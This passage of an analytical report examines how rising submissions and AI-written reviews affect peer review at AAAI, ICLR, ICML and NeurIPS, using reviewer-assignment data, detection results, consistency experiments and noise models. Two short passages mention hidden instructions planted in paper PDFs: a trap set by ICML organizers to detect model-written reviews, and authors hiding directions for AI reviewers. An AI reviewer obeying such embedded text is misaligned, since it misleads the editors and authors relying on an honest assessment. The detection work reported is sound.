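The 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) is the clearest case of fast recruiting. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) reports that it received nearly 29,000 submissions from 75,000 authors, about double the previous year's number, and that its program committee tripled to 28,000 people. *We Survived! Program Chair Reflections from Running a Massive AAAI-26 Conference*, by program chairs Jenkins and Taylor (2026), gives somewhat lower counts of nearly 26,000 papers and around 70,000 authors. On either count, papers per committee member fell from roughly 1.6 the year before to about 1.

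AAAI expected every author to join the reviewer pool and vetted them for research experience. Submissions doubled, but every paper received the minimum of two human reviews that AAAI had promised.

It is harder to say whether the reviewer pool's expertise kept up. In *Improving Robustness in Paper–Reviewer Assignment for AAAI 2026*, Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026) describe how they matched 22,495 papers to 24,854 reviewers. A program scored each pair by comparing the paper's text with the reviewer's past publications, and raised the score if the reviewer had asked for the paper. The final assignment reached 97.2% of the highest total score possible, even though the organizers gave up some of the score to prevent collusion. But that maximum depends on who is in the pool, so the figure could still be 97.2% if the recruits knew less than the previous year's reviewers.

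Only 16,010 reviewers had asked for at least one paper, so perhaps a third of the pool had expressed no interest in any. Subject areas with more submissions had slightly better matches, which Cui and colleagues attribute to a denser pool of suitable reviewers. Growth can therefore improve matching if the new papers come with new reviewers in the same area.

A reviewer who matches a paper's topic may still judge it poorly. A doctoral student whose only paper is on a narrow technique may get a higher matching score for a submission on that technique than a professor who has worked across the field. Area chairs interviewed for *Hands-Off or Hands-On?* (2026) called the recruitment of junior reviewers "suboptimal" and described reviewers with little commitment. Some chairs had to oversee more than 20 papers.

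The harm junior reviewers do depends on whom they replace. Suppose the review noise in the version where everyone submits comes from three experts, so accepted papers average 0.99. Replacing two of the experts with junior reviewers whose error variance is twice as large lowers the average to 0.86. With one expert and no other reviewers, it would be 0.70. A venue that can't find enough experts should therefore use junior reviewers, but one that invites them because they answer faster ends up with worse papers than experts would have chosen.

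### Reviews written with AI

Reviewers with too many papers, or with a paper outside their field, can have a language model write the report. Pangram's detector classified 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026 as fully AI-generated (Manusights, 2026). At ICML 2026, it classified only about half of the sampled reviews as human-written where the organizers had banned language models, and 37% where the papers' authors had allowed limited use. It classified the rest as AI-generated or mixed.

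Those shares overstate how many reviewers skipped the reading, because detectors often classify a review that a person wrote and a model polished as AI text. But in an anonymous survey after reviewing ended, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a model. Among those allowed to use one for limited purposes, 36.5% reported a forbidden use, often citing their workload or uncertainty about what was allowed. The organizers also hid instructions in the PDF that made a model insert two telltale phrases, and this trap caught about 1.5% of the reviews under the ban.

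In *The AI Review Lottery* (2024), Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues linked AI-assisted reviews to higher scores and acceptance rates. Verma and colleagues had six OpenAI models review 137 papers from a 2017 computational linguistics conference, using the conference's guidelines. Four models accepted nearly all the papers, and the other two, o3 and GPT-5, accepted about two thirds, while the conference had accepted less than a quarter. Nobody had told the models how selective to be, and a stricter prompt might have narrowed the gap.

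If every reviewer were equally generous, the venue could raise its bar, but that wouldn't fix the problem when only some papers draw a generous reviewer. ICML papers had about four reviews each on a scale from 1 to 6, and the papers' average scores had a standard deviation of about 0.7. One reviewer who scores a full point too high raises a paper's average by a quarter of a point, or about a third of a standard deviation, which can decide the outcome for a paper near the cutoff. A reviewer who accepts almost everything also gives the area chair little help in telling papers apart.

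The ICML experiment found little difference in scores or acceptance rates between the ban and the looser rule. Its organizers randomly assigned willing reviewers to one or the other. For 940 papers with reviewers from both groups, the scores differed by 0.002 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.067 to 0.071. In a separate comparison of whole papers, the conference accepted 27.0% of those under the ban and 26.5% of the others.

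However, the trial randomized rules, and many reviewers ignored them. Under the ban, 48% of the randomized reviewers' reports looked human-written, against 35% under the looser rule, so the rule changed the writing of only about one review in eight. If it affected scores only through those reviews, the interval for its effect on them is about eight times as wide, and their scores could have been half a point too high or too low without being detected. The estimate is much more precise for any use of AI, including help with reading and polishing. Based on survey answers, the rule changed behavior for about 70% of reviewers, which leaves room for an effect of only about 0.1 points. Light use of AI thus seems harmless to scores, but the trial wasn't precise enough to show whether the same is true of reviews that a model wrote.

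The looser rule also made reviews 5.5–7% longer. Area chairs rated reviews under that rule slightly better in the comparison of whole papers but not in the comparison within papers. Length accounted for about half of the difference in ratings. A venue that judges reviews by how thorough they look will tend to reward AI text.

At *Organization Science*, where over 30% of reviews now contain some AI text, Gartenberg and colleagues compared reviews of the same manuscript and accounted for each reviewer's habits. Reviews with more AI text had more discussion of theory and less of data, with each difference about a quarter of a standard deviation. They were also far harder to read, and together they covered a narrower range of concerns. An author who revises in response to them may improve a paper's framing when its main weakness is the sample.

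The AI reviews had no detectable effect on the journal's decisions to reject, but the estimate is imprecise. It is compatible with a rejection rate anywhere from 9 points lower to 15 points higher when all the reviews are AI text instead of none. Gartenberg and colleagues think editors probably ignore these reports and rely on their own judgment or the other reviewers. If so, the AI reviews are not yet lowering the standard of accepted papers, but a paper with three reports, one of them written by a model, effectively has two. The journal's figures for reviews per paper then overstate its reviewing capacity, and its editors make up the difference.

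### The case for AI reviewers

Unlike reviewers who use a model in secret, AAAI-26 openly added one labeled AI review to each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) explains that the system checked each paper in five stages, for its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. The system could run code and search the literature, and it critiqued its own draft before finishing. Reviewing all the papers took less than a day and cost under $1 a paper. The AI reviews gave no score or recommendation and did not replace any human reviewers.

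In 5,834 responses to a voluntary survey, authors and committee members rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria. The largest advantage was in spotting technical errors (0.67 points on a scale from −2 to 2). The AI reviews were rated worse for dwelling on minor issues, making technical errors and giving unhelpful suggestions. Authors favored the AI reviews more than committee members did, perhaps partly because a human reviewer can recommend rejection and this system couldn't.

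Committee members' answers about usefulness are probably the better guide. About 47% said the AI review found concerns a human would have had trouble catching, and 49% said it missed points a human would have caught. Only 14% said the AI review changed their view of the paper.

Biswas and colleagues also had a language model insert a specific flaw into each of a set of papers from the previous year's conference, then checked whether the system's reviews identified it. Across 783 altered papers, the full system caught 64% of the flaws, compared with 43% for a single request to the same kind of model. It caught about three quarters of the flaws in correctness and in evaluations, but only 45% of those in significance.

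Human reviewers might do no better. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* cites an earlier experiment at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that researchers had inserted. The papers and flaws were different, so the comparison is rough, but missing a quarter of errors seems respectable next to that result.

A catch rate doesn't measure false alarms, though. An AI reviewer that always complains about missing baselines will catch every paper that lacks them, but it will also wrongly flag every paper that includes them. In the project with 936 AI agents, referees who read only the text objected to corrected drafts almost as often as to broken ones. Authors can also learn what gets a good review from a model. Wang and colleagues survey controlled studies in which changes to a manuscript shifted AI reviewers' judgments without improving the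 evidence, and report that some authors have hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their papers.

AI reviewers' weakness at judging significance matters most for the extra papers. In the FARS assessment, sound but unimportant papers outnumbered fabricated ones, and the most frequent complaint in the AAAI survey's written comments was that the AI reviews judged novelty and importance poorly. An AI reviewer would take over some of the error-checking, but human reviewers would still have to judge importance, and the extra papers add to that work.

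AI can also help without judging papers. In a randomized trial covering over 20,000 reviews at ICLR 2025, an AI system sent some reviewers comments on their draft reviews. Of the reviewers who received comments, 27% revised their reviews. The revised reviews were longer, and evaluators who didn't know which version they were reading found them more informative. Such comments improve reviews but don't add reviewers, and they only help people who have read the paper. Authors can get similar help with their papers. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) reports that 92% of participants in pilots at ICML and at STOC, a theoretical computer science conference, found AI feedback on their papers helpful. About 35% of the theory authors found gaps that took more than an hour to fix, which reviewers then no longer had to find.

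### More willing reviewers, less reading

*Buying the Right to Monitor* (Hakobyan, 2026) models what happens when reviewers can submit a plausible report without reading the paper. An invited reviewer can decline, accept and read the paper, or accept and submit an AI report. Accepting always brings deadlines and administrative work. Reading takes effort, though less for conscientious people. A report that looks serious earns the editor's goodwill, and an AI report earns a fraction γ of that goodwill, where γ measures how convincing the AI is.

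Suppose, with invented numbers, that accepting an invitation takes 3 units of effort, a proper report earns 10 units, and reading the paper takes between 0 and 12, spread evenly across the people invited. Without AI, a person accepts only if reading takes less than 7 units, so 58% accept and all of them read the paper. An AI report earns 10γ, which makes up for the effort of accepting once γ reaches 0.3, and from then on everyone accepts.

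| How convincing AI reports are (γ) | Invitees who accept | Invitees who read the paper | Reports based on reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 58% | 58% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 58% | 58% |
| 0.6 | 100% | 33% | 33% |
| 0.9 | 100% | 8% | 8% |

At the threshold where AI reports first become convincing enough to submit, conscientious reviewers still read the papers. But people who used to decline invitations now accept and send in an AI report, so a smaller share of reviewers read what they review. As AI reports become more convincing, some conscientious reviewers start submitting them too. An editor who tracks only accepted invitations sees the reviewer shortage disappear while the reports become less informative.

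In this model, authors gain and editors lose. Polish influences only reviewers who read the paper, so authors waste less effort competing on it. Hakobyan concludes that a journal should then start detecting AI reports and accept a larger share of papers. Detection makes polish matter again, which hurts authors, and the higher acceptance rate compensates them. This advice depends on requiring that the journal's reforms leave authors no worse off. It also assumes that reviewers don't anticipate detection, which rules out the deterrent effect many editors would want.

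As the model predicts, many reviewers hand in AI text, and 53% of reviewers in Silverchair's survey use AI for some part of reviewing. But the model also predicts that many more reviewers will accept journals' invitations, and the share of accepted invitations on ScholarOne kept falling through 2024. Either AI reports don't yet earn reviewers enough goodwill to make accepting worthwhile, or other pressures on reviewers' time have outweighed the effect. Conferences that require authors to review fit the model better, because reluctant reviewers there can't decline and can only choose whether to read the paper.

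Hakobyan also treats an AI report as pure noise, which is too harsh given what the AAAI system caught. A more realistic version would give AI reports some value but count several on the same paper as one, because reviewers who consult similar models tend to raise the same points. If two of a paper's three reviewers paste in a model's report, the paper has one human review and roughly one AI review. AAAI produced its AI review for less than a dollar, labeled it, and added it to the human reviews.

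## How reliably reviews separate good papers from weak ones

Bergstrom and Gross assume that reviews get noisier as the review load grows, so a busier venue makes more mistakes. Researchers can't count those mistakes because they don't know a paper's true quality, so they measure consistency, meaning how often a different set of reviewers would have made the same decision.

The less two committees agree, the lower their average accuracy can be at best. Suppose each accepts 100 papers from the same pool, and only 50 papers are on both lists. If exactly 100 papers deserve acceptance, the best case is that these include all 50 shared papers and 50 of the 100 that only one committee chose. That makes 150 correct choices out of 200, so the committees' average accuracy is at most 75%.

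Reviewers can agree consistently and still misjudge papers, as in the invented venue where they rewarded polish. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) makes the same point.

### Two committees for the same papers

Cortes and Lawrence, the program chairs of NeurIPS in 2014, sent a random sample of about a tenth of that year's submissions to two independent committees. The 2021 program chairs repeated the experiment on a larger scale without telling the committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) compares the results.

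| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions to the conference | 1,678 | 9,122 |
| Papers in the experiment | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Both rejected, or the authors withdrew | 101 | 580 |
| Opposite decisions expected from drawing lots | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |

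In both years, about half of the list of accepted papers would have changed if NeurIPS had run its review process again. The committees did better than chance, but their average accuracy can't have been much above 75%.

Many of the disagreements were close calls. Area chairs could mark a decision as one that might go the other way. Counting those papers as agreements lowers the share of opposite decisions in 2021 from 23.0% to 16.0%. Beygelzimer and colleagues also showed area chairs the other committee's reviews. In 48% of responses, the area chair considered the paper borderline, in 45% they stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they preferred the other committee's. For 24 papers, however, the two committees were each unanimous and reached opposite conclusions.

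The 23.0% also counts 118 papers withdrawn by their authors after seeing the reviews as agreements. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) leaves them out and gets 26.6%, almost the same as the 2014 figure.

NeurIPS received more than five times as many submissions in 2021 as in 2014, and Beygelzimer and colleagues found "no evidence that the review process has become noisier with increasing scale". But the number of reviewers grew about as fast, from 1,474 to more than 8,000, so there were roughly 1.1 submissions per reviewer in both years. The experiments suggest that a venue can grow without getting worse if it finds enough reviewers, but they don't show what happens if it doesn't.

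The two experiments also can't rule out a modest decline in consistency. With only 166 papers in the first experiment, the change in the rate of opposite decisions could be anything from a 10-point drop to a 4-point rise. Both experiments took place before ChatGPT, so the committees faced neither AI-drafted papers nor AI-written reviews.

The 2021 data do show one way in which extra submissions make selection less consistent even if reviews stay just as good. Beygelzimer and colleagues recalculated the results for different acceptance rates. At a rate of about 34%, the second committee would have rejected 43% of the papers the first accepted, and at 16% it would have rejected 63%. Each committee also chose about 3% of all papers for a talk or other special billing. One picked 29 and the other 25, with only three papers in common. A journal with a fixed number of pages has to accept a smaller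 share as submissions rise, so its choices depend more on luck. The average accepted paper may still get better, as in the earlier example of the venue that accepts four papers a year.

### Estimating the noise from public scores

Duplicating a conference's reviews takes a lot of work, and NeurIPS has not done it since 2021. ICLR publishes its reviewers' scores, including those of rejected papers. Each paper has several scores, so researchers can compare how much scores vary within a paper and between papers. If scores for the same paper differ almost as much as scores for different papers, a score is weak evidence of the paper's quality.

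Huang analyzed 36,113 ICLR papers from 2017 to 2025, while submissions grew 24-fold. In Huang's model, each score depends partly on a quality that all of a paper's reviewers perceive and partly on the individual reviewer. The shared part accounts for 38–58% of the variation in scores, depending on the year. Simulating two committees per paper, Huang estimates that a new committee would change the decision on 20–25% of papers. That share rose by about 0.25 percentage points a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change.

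The method behind this seemingly encouraging result has trouble detecting unreliable reviews. With four reviewers per paper, as NeurIPS usually had in 2021, Huang's simulated committees disagreed on 21.9% of papers, while the real NeurIPS committees disagreed on 26.6%. A version with reviewers about twice as noisy also matched the NeurIPS result, so the comparison can't distinguish reviews of the estimated quality from much worse ones. Huang also used final scores, which reviewers could change after reading the authors' replies and one another's reports.

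### ICLR's first-round ratings, 2023–2027

*An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) uses reviewers' ratings from before that discussion. The ratings cover five conferences, including ICLR 2027, whose reviews appeared in November 2026. The number of reviewed papers grew from 4,833 to 40,458 over those years.

Arbuzov and colleagues use a model close to the one Bergstrom and Gross use for reviewers. Each paper has a quality drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1. Each reviewer's impression equals that quality plus a random error with variance v, the review noise, and the impression determines which rating level on the review form the reviewer chooses. Two reviewers' impressions of the same paper have a correlation of 1/(1 + v). They choose the v that best reproduces the number of papers with each combination of ratings. This v rose from 2.73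 in 2023 to 4.21 in 2027, which lowers the correlation from 0.27 to 0.19.

They then simulate a conference for each year, using that year's noise, rating scale and number of reviews. Each simulated conference accepts the 32% of papers with the highest average rating and breaks ties at random.

| Year | Reviewed papers | Reviews per paper | Correlation between two reviewers | Selection accuracy | Accepted again by fresh reviewers | Top-tenth papers rejected |
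|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4,833 | 3.75 | 0.27 | 67.5% | 56.4% | 13% |
| 2024 | 6,954 | 3.86 | 0.23 | 65.7% | 54.3% | 15% |
| 2025 | 11,423 | 4.05 | 0.22 | 64.8% | 53.6% | 16% |
| 2026 | 18,791 | 3.90 | 0.20 | 63.9% | 52.4% | 17% |
| 2027 | 40,458 | 3.09 | 0.19 | 58.5% | 47.0% | 25% |

Choosing papers at random would give an accuracy of 32%. Reviews in 2027 are still much more accurate than that, and the weakest papers rarely get in. The median accepted paper in the simulation is better than 75% of submissions, and the median rejected paper is better than 38%. But two in five of the papers that deserve acceptance are rejected, and 22% of accepted papers come from the weaker half of submissions.

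The estimate of noise is fairly reliable. The increase in noise from 2023 to 2027 is far larger than the statistical uncertainty, although the uncertainty ranges of neighboring years mostly overlap. ICLR changed its rating scale in 2026 and again in 2027, which could have distorted the comparison. Arbuzov and colleagues tested this by merging rating levels in the 2023–2025 data, and the estimated noise changed by at most 0.18.

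The accuracy figures are less reliable because they come from a simplified model of a conference. The model ranks papers by average score and breaks ties at random, whereas real area chairs read the reviews and weigh the discussion. It also treats anything a paper's reviewers have in common as a sign of quality, including a fashion they all share. With an acceptance rate of 28%, as at ICLR in 2026, the 2027 accuracy drops from 58.5% to 55.1%.

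### Why the signal weakened

Review noise measures disagreement among reviewers relative to differences between papers. It can rise because reviewers disagree more, as they would if they were tired or careless, or because papers differ less. Arbuzov and colleagues find that papers differed less at ICLR from 2023 to 2025, when the review form and rating scale stayed the same. The variance between papers fell by a third, from 0.73 to 0.49, while the variance among ratings of the same paper fell slightly, from 2.27 to 2.05.

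The change came at the top of the scale, where the share of 8s fell from 12.0% to 7.8%. An 8 meant a clear accept, a 6 just above the acceptance threshold, and a 5 just below it. Ratings of 5 became more common, while low ratings stayed at about a third. By 2025, six in ten ratings were a 5 or a 6. When most papers are that close to the threshold, ordinary disagreement between reviewers can decide which ones get in.

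ICLR accepts a fairly steady 26–33% of submissions each year, according to *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026), so its program grew along with the number of submissions. The number of papers with an average first-round rating of 6 or more grew more slowly. In 2024 there were about 1,190 such papers, enough to fill 55% of some 2,180 places. In 2025 there were about 1,520, enough to fill 41% of some 3,680 places. The conference had to fill the remaining places with papers whose first-round ratings averaged below 6.

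Arbuzov and colleagues can't tell whether the new submissions were mostly middling or reviewers became reluctant to give an 8. They note that harsher reviewers would probably have given more low ratings too, but the share of low ratings barely changed.

AI could contribute to either explanation. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) found that complaints about clarity fell from 24% of the criticisms in ICLR reviews in 2020–2022 to 10% in 2027. If language models have made nearly every paper readable, papers will look more alike even if the research is as varied as before. AI-written reviews could have a similar effect. Sharma and colleagues (2026), cited by Arbuzov and colleagues, found that fully generated reviews bunch their ratings together and don't separate good papers from weak ones. But reviews that avoid extreme ratings should have reduced low ratings as well as high ones, so they are unlikely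 to be the full explanation.

Reviews may also be less independent than the model assumes. *Twice-Told Critiques* measures how often reviews of the same paper make the same criticism. This overlap was 12% in 2026 and about 21% in 2027. So far the overlap hasn't made ratings agree more, since the correlation between two reviewers' impressions fell slightly in 2027. If it did make them agree more, a statistical model would estimate less noise in the ratings, and selection would look more accurate than it was.

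### What changed in 2027

The number of reviewed papers more than doubled between ICLR 2026 and ICLR 2027. At the 2023–2025 growth rate of 54% a year, ICLR 2027 would have had about 26,400 papers, roughly 14,000 fewer than the actual 40,458. Arbuzov and colleagues mention easier writing with AI as a common explanation, but they don't test it with their data.

In the simulated 2026 conference, selection accuracy fell by 5.4 percentage points, more than in the previous three years combined. To find out why, Arbuzov and colleagues rebuilt that conference and changed one feature at a time. The table gives a range where a feature's effect depends on the order of the changes.

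| Change from 2026 to 2027 | Accuracy lost (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Each review is noisier | 0.7 |
| Fewer reviews per paper (3.09 instead of 3.90) | 2.5–3.1 |
| Four rating levels instead of six | 1.6–2.2 |

Arbuzov and colleagues group the last two rows together as the conference's "setup", which accounts for 4.7 of the 5.4 points, but the two rows differ in how they relate to overload. Congestion means fewer reviews per paper, and Bergstrom and Gross's model predicts this kind of loss. The coarser rating scale was a choice that the organizers could have avoided with the same number of reviewers. On this reading, a bit more than 3 of the 5.4 points look like an effect of load, and about 2 look like a result of the organizers' choice.

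The four-level scale lowers accuracy this much because it creates ties. Three reviews can produce only ten different averages. In the simulation, 21% of all papers have exactly the average at which the conference runs out of places, for example from two 2s and a 3. Even if reviewers made no errors, the scale would limit accuracy to 77.5%. An area chair who reads the text of the reviews can recover some of the information lost in the scores, so the loss of accuracy at a real conference is probably smaller.

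ICLR had used a four-level scale and about three reviews per paper once before, in 2020. Huang reports that nearly a quarter of that year's papers received the same score from every reviewer. Arbuzov and colleagues cite an earlier study of ICLR from 2017 to 2020, which found that reviewers agreed least in 2020.

Arbuzov and colleagues took the 2027 ratings from a November 6 snapshot, early in the discussion period, so late reviews may since have raised the average number of reviews per paper. A return to four seems unlikely, though, because ICLR's guide told area chairs to aim for three completed reviews.

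Restoring the 2026 number of reviews would require about 33,000 more. Arbuzov and colleagues assume each would take three hours, adding roughly 50 working years to the 188 that reviewers had already spent. Accuracy would rise only from 58.5% to 60.8%. An extra review helps less when every review is noisy and most papers are close in quality, so they favor a staged process over more reviews of the same kind.

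### Does discussion repair the first round?

Errors in first-round ratings have grown, but the noise in final ratings shows no trend between 2018 and 2025, which agrees with Huang's result. In 2025, leaving out withdrawn papers, the ratings of two reviewers of the same paper had a correlation of 0.15 before discussion and 0.33 afterward. Either discussion corrects the first round's growing errors, or it makes reviewers agree without making them more accurate.

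Reviewers usually keep their scores after authors reply. In *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process*, Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues (2025) compared scores before and after the replies and found that 81% stayed the same in 2024 and 75% in 2025. Nearly all the changes were increases, but they still pushed almost a fifth of the papers in the top 30% out of that group.

Unusually low ratings change the most. Arbuzov and colleagues found that in 2025 reviewers raised half of the ratings that were more than 2.5 points below a paper's other ratings, but lowered only 5% of those equally far above. ICLR accepted 53% of papers with one low review when that reviewer raised the rating, and 19% when the reviewer didn't. The records don't show whether the higher rating led to the acceptance or followed it.

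Arbuzov and colleagues replayed the score changes in the simulation to see what they do when nobody learns anything. Each simulated rating changed in the same way as a randomly chosen real rating that had started at the same level and at a similar distance from its neighbors. Agreement in the 2025 replay rose from 0.15 to 0.26, about three fifths of the real increase, while selection accuracy fell from 61.3% to 57.7%. A third of the papers that the changes added to the accepted list deserved a place, compared with half of the papers they removed.

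The replay's design makes a fall in accuracy almost inevitable. When errors are random, the plain average of the first ratings is already close to the best available guide, so shifting ratings without new information can only make it less accurate. The replay therefore shows a bad case. It does establish that most of the extra agreement could arise without any learning, so the flat line in final scores is weak evidence that selection has held up.

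Real reviewers may learn something from authors' replies. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a study by Louis and colleagues in which reviewers raised 27.0% of ratings when the authors replied and 2.7% when they didn't. But authors with a realistic chance of acceptance are more likely to reply, so replies account for only part of the difference.

The 2021 NeurIPS experiment is a better test of whether discussion helps a committee get closer to a paper's true quality. If it did, the two committees should have ended up closer to each other, but the correlation between their average scores was 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 after it. Some authors put more effort into answering the committee that already liked their paper, which would have driven the two apart. Still, discussion seems to produce agreement mostly within a committee. If so, first-round ratings are the better measure of what reviewers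 can see in a paper, and those ratings have been getting less informative.

### Authors who withdraw

Authors withdrew 20.9% of reviewed papers at ICLR 2023 and 25.2% at ICLR 2025 after seeing their first-round scores. In 2025 they withdrew 56% of the lowest-scoring tenth of papers and 0.5% of the highest-scoring tenth. This self-screening saves area chairs work, but it happens after reviewers have done their work.

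Some authors who withdraw their papers give up on good ones. Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that, if authors decide based only on their average review score, about 9% of the papers withdrawn in 2025 were in the top quarter by quality. That is 256 papers, up from 117 in 2024. Authors who judged their own work accurately would make fewer such mistakes, but the NeurIPS survey by Rastogi and colleagues gives little reason to expect such accuracy.

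As withdrawals increase, comparing only accepted and rejected papers also tends to make peer review look more random over time, even if reviewers are as good as before. The weakest papers have gone, so those that remain are more alike and their reviews look noisier. Leaving out withdrawn papers raises the estimated first-round noise for 2025 from 3.58 to 5.08. Huang ran into the same problem. With two reviewers per paper in every year, the simulated committees' disagreement rate rose by 0.62 points a year among papers that reached a decision. When Huang included withdrawn papers, the increase fell to 0.21 points a year, which could be chance.

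### Citations as a second yardstick

All of these estimates treat reviewers' shared opinion as quality. Later citations provide a test from outside the review process. Wang and colleagues' survey describes Samsun Knight's *Flooded Gateways* (2026), which links ICLR's growth to weaker selection. Knight estimates that submissions grew 25% a year before ChatGPT and 59% a year after it. In a sample of 18,787 submissions, acceptance also became less closely related to later citations. Knight proposes that reviewers had less attention for each paper and that good writing was no longer a useful sign of quality.

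Both mechanisms are plausible, and the second fits the drop in complaints about clarity. The timing is less convincing. Authors submitted their ICLR 2023 papers in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release, and Arbuzov and colleagues already count 43% more reviewed papers for that conference than for the previous year's. The earlier growth rate also depends on the starting point. The number of reviewed papers grew about 37% a year from 2018 to 2022, but only 13% in the last of those years.

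The weaker link to citations is harder to judge, because Wang and colleagues give neither its size nor how Knight measured it. Missing data could produce such a result. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* found citation records for 77.1% of ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2025. Most of the missing papers were rejected and never posted on arXiv. Those papers probably have few citations, so leaving them out makes rejected papers look better cited than they are. If the missing share grew along with the conference, the link would appear to weaken even if reviewers chose just as well. Recent papers have also had less time to collect citations.

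Even before the flood of AI-drafted papers, review scores were not strongly linked to later citations. Cortes and Lawrence found essentially no correlation (0.05) between the review scores of 414 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2014 and their citations seven years later. Among 680 rejected papers they traced, higher scores went with more citations. They conclude that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but not good ones. Su and colleagues found the reverse in ICML 2023 data, where scores separated accepted papers somewhat but rejected ones hardly at all. Citations are too crude a measure to show how much selection has worsened since 2023.

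### How much of the predicted harm is measured

ICLR 2027 had 8.4 times as many papers as ICLR 2023 and about 6.9 times as many reviews, so reviewing capacity grew almost as fast as submissions. One reason, described in *Execution and Evaluation* (2026), is a rule that from 2025 every submission had to have an author registered to review. Reviews per paper stayed close to four until submissions jumped in 2027.

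The ratings also show that reviews came to reveal less about a paper. In Bergstrom and Gross's model, the relevant quantity is the error in a paper's combined score, whose variance is roughly the noise variance of one review divided by the number of reviews. Relative to the variance in paper quality, this error variance was 0.73 in 2023, 1.00 in 2026 and 1.36 in 2027. It nearly doubled while the load grew more than eightfold.

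In the earlier worked example, the venue had a fixed number of reviewing hours, so its error variance grew in proportion to the load. If that had happened at ICLR, the same model would put selection accuracy in 2027 at about 48% instead of 58.5%. ICLR has done much better than that because it can require its authors to review. A journal that relies on volunteers can't do this, but journals seldom publish the scores of rejected papers, so nobody can make the same estimate for them.

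Selection accuracy is modelled for every year, and the size of the 2027 drop depends on a simulated conference that uses only first-round averages. Arbuzov and colleagues show that noise rose along with submissions, but they don't show that the extra submissions caused it. Most of the increase in noise through 2025 came from papers looking more alike, which reviewer fatigue would not cause.

If ICLR accepted the top 32% of papers by first-round average in both 2023 and 2025, and quality is normally distributed, the variances above imply that accepted papers had an average quality of about 5.65 on the rating scale in 2023 and 5.33 in 2025. With perfect selection, the averages would have been 5.89 and 5.56. Selection mistakes therefore lowered the average by about a quarter of a point in both years, so the whole decline comes from the submissions or from reviewers who rate the same work more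 harshly. Selection became less accurate, but the loss stayed about the same because the papers were closer in quality, so choosing the wrong one did less harm.

The year 2027 may be different. In the simulation, the average quality of accepted papers drops by about a tenth of a standard deviation compared with 2026, mainly because of fewer reviews and a coarser scale. That is close to the 0.13 drop in the worked example, where the cost of submitting halved and the heavier load made reviews noisier. No one has yet sent a sample of 2027 papers to a second committee, which would show how much of the loss remains after discussion and the area chairs' judgment.

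## Where rejected papers go, and when an acceptance stops being trusted

A rejected paper usually gets another chance, whether it is weak or a good paper that a noisy committee turned down. Selective venues reject most submissions. NeurIPS accepted 5,290 of 21,575 submissions in 2025, or about 25%, and ICML accepted 27%, according to figures in *Local AI pre-screening for human triple-blind peer review in health sciences*. When authors submit a rejected paper to another venue, new reviewers evaluate it from scratch.

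Suppose every paper has a 25% chance of acceptance at each venue, and three reviewers read it each time. If authors give up after n rejections, they submit each paper (1 − 0.75ⁿ)/0.25 times on average.

| Attempts before giving up | Reviews used per paper | Papers eventually accepted | Reviews used per paper if places are fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 25% | 3.0 |
| 3 | 6.9 | 58% | 8.2 |
| 6 | 9.9 | 82% | 16.0 |

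The last column assumes that the venues together have room for only a quarter of all papers. The more times authors resubmit rejected papers, the lower each submission's chance of acceptance, which drops to 9% with three attempts and 5% with six. With six attempts, reviewers do more than five times as much work as with one to publish the same number of papers from the same number written.

Weak papers also stay in circulation longer because they are less likely to be accepted each time. If a paper can be submitted up to six times, one with a 50% chance of acceptance each time is submitted 2.0 times on average, and one with a 10% chance is submitted 4.7 times.

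Little is known about how often real authors resubmit rejected papers. In *Science Utopia?* (2026), a simulation in which language models play the researchers, the simulated authors resubmitted 84% of rejected papers, with a fixed cost for each resubmission. Papers rejected at least once went through 3.84 attempts on average.

*Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* searched arXiv and indexed venues for 24,900 rejected ICLR submissions and did not find 71.2% of them. This is an upper limit on how many authors gave up on their papers, because it includes papers that were resubmitted and rejected elsewhere. The rejected papers that did reappear were statistically similar to accepted ones on the study's main measures, so ICLR had probably rejected some of them by mistake. ICLR later accepted 280 papers it had previously rejected.

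### Why the bar has to sit above the quality wanted

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level Analysis of Conference Peer Review*, model resubmission as a game between a prestigious conference and its authors. The conference first commits to a threshold for review scores. Each author then chooses between submitting there and sending the paper to a safe venue that accepts everything. Publication is worth 1 in the safe venue and V in the conference. A rejection only delays publication, and each round of delay multiplies the value of publishing by a factor η below 1.

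In the main version of the model, authors know exactly how good their papers are, and reviewers judge quality with some error. If a paper has a chance P of acceptance in each round, resubmitting it until it gets in has an expected value of PV/(1 − η(1 − P)). This beats the safe venue when P exceeds (1 − η)/(V − η). In one example V is 5 and η is 0.7, so a 7% chance is enough. Authors learn nothing from a rejection, so a paper worth submitting once is worth resubmitting until the conference accepts it.

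The conference therefore eventually accepts every paper with at least a 7% chance of acceptance per round, and its real standard is the quality that gives a paper exactly that chance. Zhang and colleagues call the difference between the announced bar and this real standard the resubmission gap. If each paper gets one review, with a normally distributed error of standard deviation 1, the gap is 1.48. A conference that wants papers of quality 0 or better has to set its bar at 1.48. If it set the bar at 0, it would eventually publish papers as weak as −1.48.

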